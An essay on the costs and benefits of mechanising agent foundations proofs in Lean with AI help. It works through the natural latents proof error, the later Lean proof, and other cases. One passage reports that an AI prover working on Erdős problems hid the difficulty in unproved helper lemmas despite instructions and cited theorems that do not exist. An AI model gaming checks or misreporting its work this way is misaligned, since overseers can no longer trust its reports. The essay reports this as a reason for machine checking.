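Suppose an agent foundations paper has ten pages and complete written proofs, and Mathlib contains the background it needs. Suppose also that its author has never used Lean and that an hour of their time costs $50. The optimisation papers contain about 1.2 definitions, theorems and other items per page, so assume this paper has twelve and that mechanising them takes 2,700 lines of Lean.

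For the work by hand, assume:

- a month, or 160 hours, to learn Lean;
- Wiedijk's week per page, or 400 hours, with a fifth of it for definitions and statements and the rest for proofs, roughly as Bai and colleagues' system divided its tokens;
- four days of upkeep in the first year.

For the work with AI, assume:

- 20 hours to learn to read Lean;
- two hours to settle and check each of the twelve items;
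- 13 hours to supervise the proofs, at Ilin's rate of about five hours per thousand lines (the student's rate was nearer three);
- one day of upkeep in the first year.

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Lean | 160 hours | 20 hours |
| Definitions and statements | 80 hours | 24 hours |
| Proofs | 320 hours | 13 hours |
| Upkeep in the first year | 32 hours | 8 hours |
| Total | 592 hours | 65 hours |
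| Cost of that time | $29,600 | $3,250 |

The author also has to pay for the AI. The optimisation papers used about 5.4 million tokens a page, so ten pages would need 54 million. Garg's tokens cost about $0.70 per million on average and Ilin's about $2.20, so the bill would be $40 to $120. If the AI also has to build missing background, a safer estimate is about $2,000, the average for Soltani Moakhar and colleagues' papers, though their first five took about a month each of a $200 subscription. The author's time will cost many times more than the AI unless the background is missing and the list price applies.

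The figures for learning, checking and upkeep are guesses. Wiedijk's rate is for undergraduate textbooks and older tools. Research papers are denser, which would slow mechanisation by hand, but improvements in Mathlib and Lean's automation would speed it up.

Two changes to the assumptions affect the result most. If the paper needs another 10,000 lines of background, Ilin's rate adds 48 hours of supervision, or about a week of work. Writing those lines by hand, at the estimate's rate of 2,700 lines in 400 hours, adds nearly 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because people write shorter code than AI systems do, but the difference is still large.

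AI saves least on papers with unsettled definitions, the kind most typical of agent foundations. If each item needs ten hours of thought instead of two, the total rises to 161 hours with AI and 688 by hand, so AI cuts the labour by a factor of about four instead of nine.

### Whose hours are spent

Agent foundations probably lacks people more than money. Resolution's agent foundations team, for example, has five members. On the estimate above, a member who already knew Lean would take about eleven weeks to mechanise a ten-page paper by hand, or more than 4% of the team's working year. With AI, the same member would take 45 hours, or about 0.5% of the team's year.

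Researchers would otherwise spend those hours looking for definitions, which many of them regard as the bottleneck. If they are right, $50 an hour understates what the field loses. But some of the hours still go on definitions. An author who spends two hours deciding exactly what a term means is doing ordinary agent foundations work that a careful paper would have required anyway. The 41 hours in the estimate for learning Lean, supervising proofs and upkeep are what mechanisation actually diverts from that work. Supervision may also be a greater burden than its hours suggest, since the student in the rounding project was surprised by how exhausting it was to watch Claude work.

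Somebody else could do most of that work. One candidate is the mathematician behind the Manifund proposal, whose budget was mostly salary. Hiring such a person takes little research away from the field unless they would otherwise have worked on definitions. Mechanising the theorem about natural latents took about a month, which is reasonable for a newcomer's project but a lot of research time for one of the few people who develop the theory to give up.

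Students could also do the work, which can teach them the mathematics. Alper's group has undergraduates mechanise basic results for this reason. AI systems may reduce this benefit, because a student learns less from a proof that a machine completes. Scientific American reports that Hariharan's team had planned to use part of the sphere-packing project for an undergraduate thesis, but the AI system Gauss finished it first.

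If a definition is ambiguous, a student or hired mathematician would have to ask what the author meant, as the student in the rounding project asked a co-author. In a field this small, the author may be the only person who can answer.

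## Whether proof checking catches errors that matter

Mechanisation is worth those hours only if unchecked proofs contain damaging mistakes that a proof assistant would catch in time. Agent foundations has one well-documented case. In August 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell published a proof that they expected most of their later research to rest on. Within two months, two researchers had shown that one of its steps was false. A year after the original, Lorell had a new proof, produced with AI systems, that Lean accepts but Lorell had not read closely.

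### The conjecture

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 500 times, then another 500 times, and records the number of heads in each batch as X and Y. Given the bias, neither count helps predict the other, and one batch gives about as good an estimate of the bias as both, so the bias is at least approximately a natural latent. It is a stochastic one, because 500 flips cannot determine its tenth decimal place. A deterministic natural latent would be something that either batch nearly determines, such as a rounded value of the bias. If the rounding is too coarse, X and Y remain related even given the rounded value, and if it is too fine, the two batches often give different values. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that some compromise always does nearly as well as the best stochastic latent.

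Wentworth and Lorell wanted the result because deterministic latents give a cleaner guarantee that two minds with different models of the world will share a concept. They write in *Natural Latents* (2025) that an earlier paper using stochastic latents needed an "ugly and confusing caveat on everything".

The conjecture measures errors in bits. I(X;Y|V) is how much X and Y still reveal about each other to someone who knows V. H(Γ|X) is how uncertain someone who knows X remains about Γ. In the form that Lorell eventually proved, the conjecture says that there is a number C, the same for every distribution with finitely many outcomes, such that for any latent V

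min over Γ of [ I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ] ≤ C × [ I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X) ],

where Γ ranges over functions of X and Y. The first term on each side measures how far the latent fails to account for the relation between X and Y. The other two terms on the right measure how much one observation adds about V for someone who already has the other. Those on the left are stricter, because they count any remaining doubt about Γ.

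If all of V's errors are zero, the conjecture is easy to prove. The possible pairs of X and Y then fall into separate blocks, X and Y are independent within each block, and either X or Y alone determines the block. It is harder to show that the same holds approximately when the errors are small but not zero.

### A worked example

Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be X flipped with probability 0.1. X and Y perfectly determine the value of a constant function, but that value explains none of the 0.531 bits they share. A function that copies X explains all of them, but someone who sees only Y is still 0.469 bits uncertain about its value. No function does better than that.

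A latent with some randomness does better. An example is a V that matches X and Y with probability 0.96 when they agree and is a fair coin toss when they disagree.

| Latent | Dependence left between X and Y | Error given X | Error given Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Random V | 0.059 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.269 |

The best function has about 1.75 times the error of V, so C must be at least 1.75.

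### The proof of August 2025

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof and said a constant of 2 or 3 would be fine. They then spent most of the next four months on the problem and announced a solution in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

The first half of the proof is a lemma about resampling. It replaces the value of a latent V with a new value V′, drawn using only what Y implies about V. Once Y is known, X then adds nothing about V′, so one of the three errors is exactly zero. The lemma shows that the corresponding error, which measures how much Y adds about V′ once X is known, is at most nine times the larger of the two original errors. The second half improves the resampled latent until no error can fall without another rising, and then merges the values that predict the same thing. This produces a function, but only if the resampling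 has made one error zero.

The lemma compares probability distributions by their KL divergence, which measures how much worse people predict outcomes from a distribution P if they use another distribution Q instead. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, argued for it in three steps:

1. Replace V with a variable that equals V with probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by p. If the lemma failed anywhere, it would therefore also fail for tiny errors, so it is enough to prove it for those.
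2. For tiny errors, the KL divergence is almost exactly twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes.
3. The Hellinger distance is an ordinary straight-line distance between lists of square roots. If ε is the larger original error, three hops of length at most √(ε/2) connect the two distributions that matter. The whole distance is at most 3√(ε/2), and twice its square is 9ε.

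Step 2 is wrong. It uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by the first few terms of a series. The terms here are powers of (√P − √Q)/√P, and dropping the later ones is safe only if that ratio is small. But step 1 shrinks √P and √Q by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change for any outcome except the blank.

Suppose P gives an outcome probability 100z, Q gives it probability z, and both assign the rest to a second outcome. As z shrinks, P and Q become almost identical. For small z, their KL divergence is about 362z in natural units, while the approximation, twice the squared Hellinger distance, is about 162z. The approximation remains too low by a factor of more than two however small z gets, and replacing 100 with a large enough number makes that factor as large as one likes.

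The lemma itself is false too, and a commenter on a later post suggested why. Its assumptions limit only the average errors under the original distribution, where some combinations of values may be very rare. Resampling can make those combinations common, so their errors count for much more.

### How two researchers found the flaw

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had meant to try for the bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell closed it just before the pair started. Gillen and Harwood decided instead to work through the proof for practice and try to improve the constant (Harwood and Gillen, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*). Gillen had already commented under the lemma that its first step "feels like magic".

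Harwood and Gillen found the flaw after about 20 hours, with the help of a computer search. They had already read the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. They ran the search to see whether a smaller constant was plausible, and it turned up a case where the error grew more than tenfold. One of them was sure that this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in the code. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had also put them down to numerical error. Harwood and Gillen confirmed the counterexample with high-precision arithmetic software, in which they also found a bug.

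They reported the problem in mid-October. The proof's authors first replied that the neglected term might still vanish, so the flaw was "not obviously" fatal. After more work they agreed that the flaw was fatal, and Lorell helped to strengthen the counterexamples until the error could grow by any factor, which meant that no larger constant could have repaired the lemma.

Human checking succeeded here, but a small field cannot count on such successes. This one depended on two people having time to study somebody else's proof for practice, and on a numerical result they almost dismissed. Most of the comments under the announcement had offered congratulations or discussed what the theorem meant.

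### The damage and the change of error measure

Wentworth and Lorell had expected the theorem to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward" and planned to largely abandon stochastic latents. They had already rewritten a paper around the theorem, and had to add a note that the proof had a fatal flaw. While still working through the counterexamples, they were more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

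Because the lemma was false for KL divergence, they also doubted whether KL divergence was the right way to measure a latent's errors. At the end of October, Lorell (2025) proved a version for the Jensen–Shannon divergence in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. This divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, so an outcome that is rare under one and common under the other contributes to both comparisons. Its square root is also a true distance, so one can add up hops as in step 3 without approximation. If each of the original errors is ε, the resampled latent's errors are at most (2√ε + √ε)² = 9ε, the same factor as in the faulty proof.

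Lorell was unsure whether to adopt the new measure, which looked somewhat ad hoc. A commenter defended KL divergence because it measures the loss from predicting with the wrong model, and minds should prefer models for which that loss is low. Harwood and Gillen doubted that a change was necessary, since they had searched for counterexamples to the theorem itself and found none. They were right: the 2026 proof uses the original measure. Unlike the failed proof in Lakatos's classroom, which led to a better concept, this one led to a substitute that the theorem did not need, though there was good reason to look for one.

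Another partial repair, proved with a language model's help, kept KL divergence. Imposing both of the conditions about X and Y on a distribution, one after the other, produces a divergence from the original distribution no larger than the sum of the divergences from imposing each separately. Measuring everything from the original distribution avoids the problem with rare combinations, but the result did not rescue the theorem.

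Harwood and Gillen kept working on the theorem part time, with ARIA funding Harwood's share. They hoped to show that no stochastic latent could do much better than the best constant or copy, since these functions are always available. A reader pointed out that this cannot work in general. Suppose X and Y are strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k and are otherwise independent. The first k bits are a perfect deterministic latent, but a constant and a copy each have an error of k bits. Harwood and Gillen came close to a proof for pairs of fair bits, where the best function had at most about 1.82 times the error of the best latent. In January 2026 they suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in a year or two.

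### The Lean proof and its constants

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026, after about a month of experiments with AI systems, Lorell announced a complete Lean proof with C = 1771. Lorell did not write the proof out in prose and had not gone over its internals carefully.

Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable to do the same thing. The model produced an argument with a large constant, then spent a further week trying to mechanise it, finding and repairing flaws dozens of times. The researcher gave up because it was unclear how much of the argument was valid, but trying to mechanise it in Lean had kept anyone from mistaking it for a proof. A reader who had independently written the conjecture in Lean by hand used Lorell's files to prove that statement too, and checked the result with Comparator.

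A constant of 1771 is not much use by itself. In the worked example, it guarantees a function with a total error of at most about 476 bits, while copying X gives an error of 0.469 bits. The theorem is useful in practice only when the stochastic errors are very small. Other people soon used AI systems to help improve the constant to 698, then 517, then 96, and eventually to below 7. One contributor rewrote that last version from end to end as a single proof. With C = 7, the guarantee in the worked example is 1.9 bits, which is still worse than copying X.

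The best constant C for the general theorem lies between 2 and 7. Lorell's experiments had suggested about 1.84, close to what Harwood and Gillen had found, but these early searches covered only small cases and underestimated it. Contributors raised the lower bound to 1.94 and then 1.96, and one of them then constructed a distribution that requires C to be greater than 2. That last argument is a computation in exact arithmetic, done outside Lean. When X and Y are single bits, a factor of 2 is enough, and a contributor published proofs of this on paper and in Lean.

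### What people learned from a proof that nobody had read

The Lean proof established that the theorem is true, so researchers can now work with deterministic latents knowing that they lose at most a constant factor. But it did not explain why the theorem is true. When a commenter asked what made such a simple statement so hard to prove, Lorell had no idea, and hoped that a simpler proof would reveal something. The faulty proof of 2025 had been more informative, because its authors had to work out its structure themselves and reported new insights into how the best latents behave.

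Lorell's proof gave other people a constant they could try to lower, and Lean would check the result. Contributors were particularly interested in a small constant because they expected a nearly optimal proof to show more of how the problem works, whereas a proof with a constant of 500 could rely on steps that have little to do with the problem.

Some of the clearest insight came from a false variant of the theorem. One reader disliked the use of a sum, which lets a function do badly on one error if it does well on another. The reader wanted Γ to explain the relation between X and Y at least as well as V does, with only the other errors allowed to grow. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample that fits the worked example. In it, V reveals X one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. V then explains slightly more than a constant does, so Γ cannot be constant. V's other errors total 0.00469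 bits, but those of any non-constant function total at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times more. This factor grows without limit as V reveals X more rarely. The theorem has to allow errors to be traded against one another because a single function cannot mix two functions in any proportion, as a random latent can.

People also disagree about how much the theorem matters. One contributor, who extended it to any number of observed variables, did not think it "particularly important for the broader natural abstractions agenda" compared with much else, and had spent many tokens but little time on it. That is hard to reconcile with what Wentworth and Lorell wrote in 2025. Both views may be reasonable, because the theorem lets Wentworth and Lorell drop a caveat from their papers, which is valuable to them, but does not show that natural latents are the right account of concepts. The same contributor's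 first extension also illustrates a limit of proof checking. The proof was valid, but it was about a weaker kind of natural latent than the one intended, and the contributor noticed only when somebody asked a question.

### Would Lean have caught the flaw sooner?

An honest attempt to mechanise the lemma would almost certainly have stopped at step 2, which conflates two claims. The first, which is true, is that for any fixed P, the approximation becomes accurate as Q approaches P. The second is stronger and false: that one degree of closeness is enough for every P at once. The proof needs the stronger claim because step 1 changes P as it shrinks the errors. In prose, "the approximation holds for small errors" can mean either claim, but in Lean an author has to state one of them. They could have proved the first, but it would not have applied where they needed it. They would have missed the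 problem only if they had left the approximation as a "sorry" because it looked standard.

In August 2025, however, before AI systems could mechanise research mathematics reliably, this would have been a laborious way to find the flaw. If the lemma's proof fills four printed pages, Wiedijk's rate of a week per page implies a month of work, after perhaps another month to learn Lean. The authors would have got stuck on the flaw before finishing, but probably not much before Harwood and Gillen wrote to them, and it would have taken several times the effort.

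*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes AI agents that translate a paper's proofs into Lean one step at a time and report any step they cannot justify. It tests them on three published statistics papers whose authors later issued corrections. The agents saw only the uncorrected versions, and in all three papers they found the error at the step identified in the correction.

In one of the papers, much as in the natural latents proof, the theorem is true but a step in its proof is false. An argument about heavy-tailed distributions drops a negative term from the wrong side of an inequality, and the agents showed that in one case the resulting inequality would make a probability at least 5/3. In another paper, about comparing forecasters, a proposition was false, and the agents built a counterexample from a single coin toss. That check took 130 minutes and cost $36.36. The authors' correction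 to the third paper, about a method for drawing random samples, took seven years to appear.

These results probably make the method look better than it is. She and Wang chose papers in which few results were affected and Mathlib covered most of the background. Still, the natural latents lemma would have been a fairly easy case, because it is short and uses only finite sums, logarithms and elementary inequalities. A check costing as much as a meal and taking an afternoon might have shown Wentworth and Lorell the flaw before they announced the theorem and rewrote a paper around it.

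### Errors found by mechanisation in physics and learning theory

A physicist has found a mistake of nearly the same form in a standard reference. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second Higgs field to the Standard Model of particle physics. The model has a stable state only if its potential energy has a lower limit, and in 2006 Maniatis and three colleagues published a widely cited test for whether it does. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to add the test to a Lean library for physics, and chose the 2006 paper because it looked easy and likely to be correct.

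The energy can be written as K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k), where K is a positive number that measures the strength of the fields and k is a list of three numbers that one can think of as a direction. The 2006 test considers one direction at a time. If J₄ is positive, or if J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative, the energy in that direction has a lower limit. But there may be no single lower limit that holds for all directions. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². Let k₁ = cos t and k₂ = −sin t. The lowest energy in that direction is about −25 when t is 0.2 and about −2,500 when t is 0.02, and it keeps falling without limit as t approaches zero. Every direction still passes the test, because J₄ is positive except at t = 0, where the energy is zero. The 2006 argument and the proof of the natural latents lemma both use something that holds in each case separately as if it held for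 all cases at once.

The mistake lasted for twenty years, but Tooby-Smith does not expect it to have affected many later results. It concerns only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use a simpler criterion, which the mistake does not affect. Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper by mechanising it. The paper was also one of the first in physics that anyone tried to mechanise, so Tooby-Smith worries that there are many more such errors. One paper is a small sample, but it is more informative than a paper chosen because someone suspected an error.

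Learning theory is closer to agent foundations, because Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda builds on it. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, mechanised a large part of statistical learning theory with AI help, and found and resolved implicit assumptions and missing details in standard textbooks. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a Lean library of 354 theorems, corrects a 2024 paper by Krapp and Wirth. The correction concerns measurability, the condition a set must meet to be assigned a probability. Authors often leave such conditions unstated, which is fine for most practical purposes, but the conditions are less safe to assume in a theory of agents that have to learn about very general environments.

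Errors in ordinary papers appear to be common but mostly repairable. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that helps researchers mechanise their own work. Its authors tried the system on three of their papers. In one, five of the seven results did not hold as printed, and in another, 15 of the 29 needed revision. A central formula in the first paper gave 3/2 in a case where the true value was 3/4. The authors kept the formula and added the conditions it needs. Elsewhere they had to weaken a result because their estimator's error could shrink more slowly than they had claimed.

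An AI reviewer had found the errors in those five results by reading the paper in ordinary language, before the system wrote any Lean. Much of what people credit to mechanisation may therefore come from having an AI system read every line with suspicion, which takes less work. But as She and Wang point out, an AI reviewer can sound just as sure when it is wrong, so people have to verify each error it reports themselves. A counterexample in Lean removes that doubt, and it needs much less code than a full proof because it involves only the definitions and one particular case. Both teams that studied the resampling lemma saw counterexamples but took them for numerical errors. If either team had been able to check one in Lean, it would have known at once that the lemma was false.

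## Whether mechanised statements let AI systems do useful research

People who want to mechanise early hope that AI systems will answer many research questions once researchers have written them down precisely. That happened with the natural-latents theorem. Two other projects from 2026 show more clearly how people and AI systems divided the work, because the researchers recorded who did what. One project settled a question about predicting sequences, and the other worked out what happens when programs can read each other's code before choosing how to act.

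### Kosoy's question about two measures

One aim of Vanessa Kosoy's research group, CORAL, is to understand how learning algorithms exploit patterns made of simpler patterns, as Kosoy explains in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. In 2026 Kosoy published three papers on a basic learning problem, predicting a sequence one symbol at a time. In theory the ideal method is Solomonoff induction, which eventually predicts any sequence as well as any predictor that a computer could run, but no computer can run Solomonoff induction itself. Kosoy wants predictors that are fast and provably make few mistakes on sequences with a simple structure, and so needs a measure of simplicity that a fast algorithm can exploit.

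*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) measures a sequence partly by the size of the smallest program that builds it by joining pieces end to end. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) adds measures for other kinds of repetition. Two of these added measures matter here, and the word aaabbbb can illustrate both.

Zipline complexity concerns programs that interleave pieces. Such a program takes one symbol from each piece in turn and stops when it needs a symbol that isn't there. It can build aaabbbb as follows:

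1. Interleave the single letters a, b and b to make a piece q, which is abb.
2. Interleave q with itself to make a piece r, which is aabbbb.
3. Interleave r with q. The symbols come out as a, a, a, b, b, b, b, and then q has run out.

A program's size is the total number of ingredients in its steps, here 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, and a word's zipline complexity is the size of the smallest program that produces it. Interleaving saves nothing on a word this short, but a program can use the same piece many times, so the savings grow quickly. For example, in the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 0110100110010110, the symbols in odd positions form the same sequence again, and those in even positions form it with 0 and 1 swapped. A zipline program of size 38 can therefore produce the sequence's first 1,024 symbols.

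The arithmetic repetition complexity of a string is the smallest total number of letters written outright and copying rules needed to produce it. Each rule copies symbols from earlier positions to later ones, and both the positions it reads from and those it writes to are evenly spaced. For example, with the positions of aaabbbb numbered from 0 to 6, one can write an a at position 0 and a b at position 3, then copy positions 0 and 1 to positions 1 and 2, and positions 3 to 5 to positions 4 to 6. This uses two letters and two rules, so the complexity is at most four.

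Copying does better on this word, but the word also shows, on a small scale, a weakness of copying. The piece abb occupies positions 1, 3 and 5. Its first two letters also appear at positions 0 and 4, and again at positions 2 and 6. A rule has to copy forwards, but none of these three appearances is the earliest for every letter. The a comes earliest at position 0, while the first b comes earliest at position 3, in a different appearance. Each time the earliest appearance changes, copying may need another rule. In a long word with many such changes, it might need far more rules than a zipline program has ingredients.

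Kosoy proved that the arithmetic repetition complexity of a word of n symbols is at most about n^(1/3) times its zipline complexity, then asked whether that factor was the best possible. The answer matters because the paper also describes a predictor that runs in polynomial time and makes at most about A log n mistakes, where A is the sequence's arithmetic repetition complexity. If the true factor were only a power of log n, the same predictor would do well on every sequence with a short zipline program, a guarantee that no known polynomial-time predictor has.

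### How AI systems answered it

Four months later, Mayer (2026), a member of Kosoy's group, showed in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* that the right exponent is 1/4. Arithmetic repetition complexity is never more than 2n^(1/4) times zipline complexity, and no smaller exponent works for all long words. For a word of a million symbols, Kosoy's bound allows a factor of about 254 and the new one about 63.

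The improvement comes from treating short turns differently. Kosoy's proof can be read as adding a few rules each time a new appearance of a piece becomes the earliest. Many of these turns are very short and occur close together near the start of a piece. The new proof chooses a threshold μ, copies the symbols before it one at a time, and adds rules for each turn only after it. The number of rules per ingredient is then roughly μ + √n/μ. Raising μ means copying more single symbols but leaves fewer turns to handle, and the two terms balance when μ is n^(1/4).

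To show that no better result is possible, the proof constructs words in which many appearances of a piece take turns at being earliest, and fills each turn with random bits. A single rule is very unlikely to copy many of these bits. If H appearances take turns, copying needs about H rules per ingredient, ignoring logarithms, and the word must be about H⁴ symbols long.

For prediction this is mostly a negative result. Kosoy's predictor may still do well on sequences with short zipline programs, but nobody can prove it by comparing these two measures. Kosoy had already tried a narrower definition, the "synchronous" program, in which all appearances of a piece have the same spacing, as they do in the Thue–Morse program but not in the one for aaabbbb. The copying measure is never larger than the size of a synchronous program, so the predictor has a good guarantee for words with short synchronous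 programs. However, Mayer shows that some words need a synchronous program nearly n^(1/4) times as large as their smallest zipline program.

According to Mayer's appendix, Kosoy posed the question, and AI systems worked on it in rounds that Mayer started, stopped and redirected. OpenAI's Codex found the first words for which copying is worse by a power of n, with an exponent of 1/6, and the first upper bound of order n^(1/4), apart from a logarithm. Claude Opus found the first words that need an exponent close to 1/4. Mayer asked for a better exponent, simpler proofs and a different construction, and chose which proofs to publish. AI systems also wrote the Lean code and drafted the text, which Mayer edited.

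### What Lean added to the review

Codex reviewed Claude's work blind, Claude reviewed Codex's, and a random tenth of the work was due for a further independent audit. Codex also audited the whole paper four times. Three of these audits found errors, which the AI systems corrected and rechecked, and the fourth found only a minor problem. Mayer does not say how serious the errors were, or whether they were in the proofs or only in how the text presented them. Several rounds of review had missed these errors, and the fourth audit's result is weak evidence that a fifth would find nothing.

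Mayer read the main text in full but read the appendices, which contain most of the detailed proofs, only at the level of their arguments. Mayer still noticed that one argument about synchronous programs lacked a converse, but there is no record of a person checking every line. Lean lets a reader concentrate on the definitions and on the formal statements of the upper bound, the lower bound and the corollary that combines them, instead of checking a long appendix or relying on reviewers that had already missed errors. Mayer compared these formal statements with the text. The Lean code covers every numbered step of the paper's own argument, except some comparisons that depend on other people's results.

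Lean probably mattered less in finding the answer. Kosoy's question was already precise in ordinary mathematics, as two definitions and an inequality, and Mayer does not report that the AI systems needed a Lean version to make progress. The case is therefore better evidence for asking precise questions than for mechanising them first.

Google DeepMind's work on Erdős problems gives Lean a larger role. The system that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe starts from a Lean file with a "sorry" in place of the proof, and uses Lean's error messages to revise each attempt. It often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a helper lemma that restated the goal, and left that lemma unproved. Explicit instructions not to do this didn't stop it. In other attempts it left steps unproved and cited established theorems for them that turned out not to exist. A tired reader might accept either kind of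 attempt, but Lean reports the missing proof. People could therefore leave the system to work on hundreds of problems and read only what passed.

### Programs that read each other's code

In open-source game theory, each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before it chooses. This is a simplified setting for a central question in agent foundations, how an agent should reason about others that may be reasoning about it. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library of nine such programs for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The researchers proved the outcome of each of the 45 pairings in Lean by hand, including each program against itself. They then built a pipeline of AI agents that turns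 a plain-language description of a strategy into a mechanised theorem about its outcomes, and the pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 results.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is one of the best-known programs in the field. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates.

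DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself when k is large enough. This is harder to see, because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, and that depends on what the other can prove about it. One might therefore expect both searches to fail and both copies to defect. Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".

1. Suppose P has a proof of at most k symbols.
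2. DupocBot's search will find this proof, so DupocBot will cooperate and P will be true.
3. The logic that the programs search in can follow steps 1 and 2, so it proves "if P has a proof of at most k symbols, then P is true".
4. This is the condition that Löb's theorem requires, so P has a proof.

The ordinary theorem places no limit on the length of that last proof, which might be too long for DupocBot to find. Critch (2016) proved a bounded version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. This version guarantees a proof of at most k symbols once k passes some threshold, so both copies find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem leads an agent to take the smaller bill in the five-and-ten problem, but here it lets two programs cooperate without either risking exploitation. Earlier programs achieved this by checking whether the opponent's code was identical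 to their own, which Critch calls fragile because a trivial difference would end the cooperation.

People had already proved all 45 theorems, so the AI pipeline's score measures competence more than it contributes to research. It still suggests that AI systems can do much of the routine work of extending a library once the library has the right definitions and a standard form for its statements.

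### An open problem and a mistaken example

The team's second paper, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question that Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open in 2022. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", has the same code as DupocBot but with cooperation and defection swapped.

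The solution uses that symmetry. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each statement into the other, and any proof of one into an equally long proof of the other. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible if the logic proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

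The argument is short, but it depends on how Duclaux and colleagues defined their logic, and the result holds for that logic. Critch and his co-authors had worked with an unspecified logic that met certain conditions. Duclaux and colleagues had to specify one, and they designed it to treat the two actions exactly alike, so that swapping the actions never lengthens a proof.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a published claim about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". Critch and his co-authors had said that DIMCID would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against every opponent once its search limit is large enough. If there is a proof that DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, you defect" is provable too, because its condition is false, so DIMCID finds a proof and defects. By Löb's theorem,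 DIMCID therefore defects whatever its opponent does. The five-and-ten agent fails for much the same reason.

Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code, about 159,000 lines in two months. About 96,000 of those lines were devoted to a single assumption. Critch's bounded theorem assumes that if the logic has a proof of some length, it can also prove that this proof exists, using a second proof that need not be much longer than the first. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker version that is still strong enough for the theorem. A person who wrote 2,700 lines in ten weeks would need nearly seven years to write 96,000, though a person would probably have found a shorter route. Few agent foundations researchers would spend years proving a step that most readers are willing to grant, but AI labour made it possible to prove it.

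The enlarged library covers twelve programs and 78 pairings, of which 69 have definite outcomes. The other nine depend on an open question in logic. In one of them, DupocBot meets a program that defects only if its opponent is CupodBot. That program searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot, fails to find one, and cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof that the other program's search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within DupocBot's limit of k symbols. The library contains a theorem that gives the outcome of this pairing in either case. AI systems did not settle the nine pairings, but the mechanised statements show what someone would have to prove to do so.

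To trust all this, a reader has to read ten definitions and the statements they care about, and rely on Foundation, an existing Lean library for logic. The closest earlier work, according to Duclaux and colleagues, is A. M. Berns's Lean library *Formalized Agent Foundations*. It mechanises an older family of programs whose proof searches have no length limit, so it avoids most of the difficulties with proof length.

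### Solving problems and posing them

In these projects, people chose the questions before AI systems proved the answers. Kosoy defined both measures and asked how far apart they could be. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and report that they did not use AI to propose hypotheses or set the direction of the research. Wentworth and Lorell had defined natural latents and stated their conjecture long before an AI system proved it.

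The earlier work can take several attempts. Kosoy began with automaticity, the size of the smallest simple machine that can work out each symbol from the digits of its position. For the Thue–Morse sequence, with positions written in binary, two states are enough because the machine only has to track whether it has read an odd number of 1s. But the measure depends on the base used to write positions, and for most real sequences there is no reason to prefer one. Kosoy therefore looked for a measure independent of the base, and arrived at zipline programs for machines that read the last digit first. Kosoy did not find an efficient predictor for those, and introduced the synchronous kind. In September, *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) restricted the programs again, to a "layered" kind, which allows a predictor that also needs little memory.

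An AI prover could have helped at each stage by testing whether a new measure had some desired property. But somebody had to decide that dependence on a base was a defect, and that a better predictor was worth accepting a narrower class of sequences. Those decisions depend on what the theory is for. Mayer's result came after the narrower definitions, but it may still inform such decisions because it shows that something is lost by using synchronous programs. At present, provers can most plausibly help with definitions by proving results that inform these decisions.

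Some evidence suggests that AI systems can do more. Mayer's systems found the constructions in the proof, so they presumably invented many of its auxiliary concepts, including early versions of the "relay words" that establish the lower bound. Such concepts are easier to judge than a definition of agency, because they succeed if the proof works.

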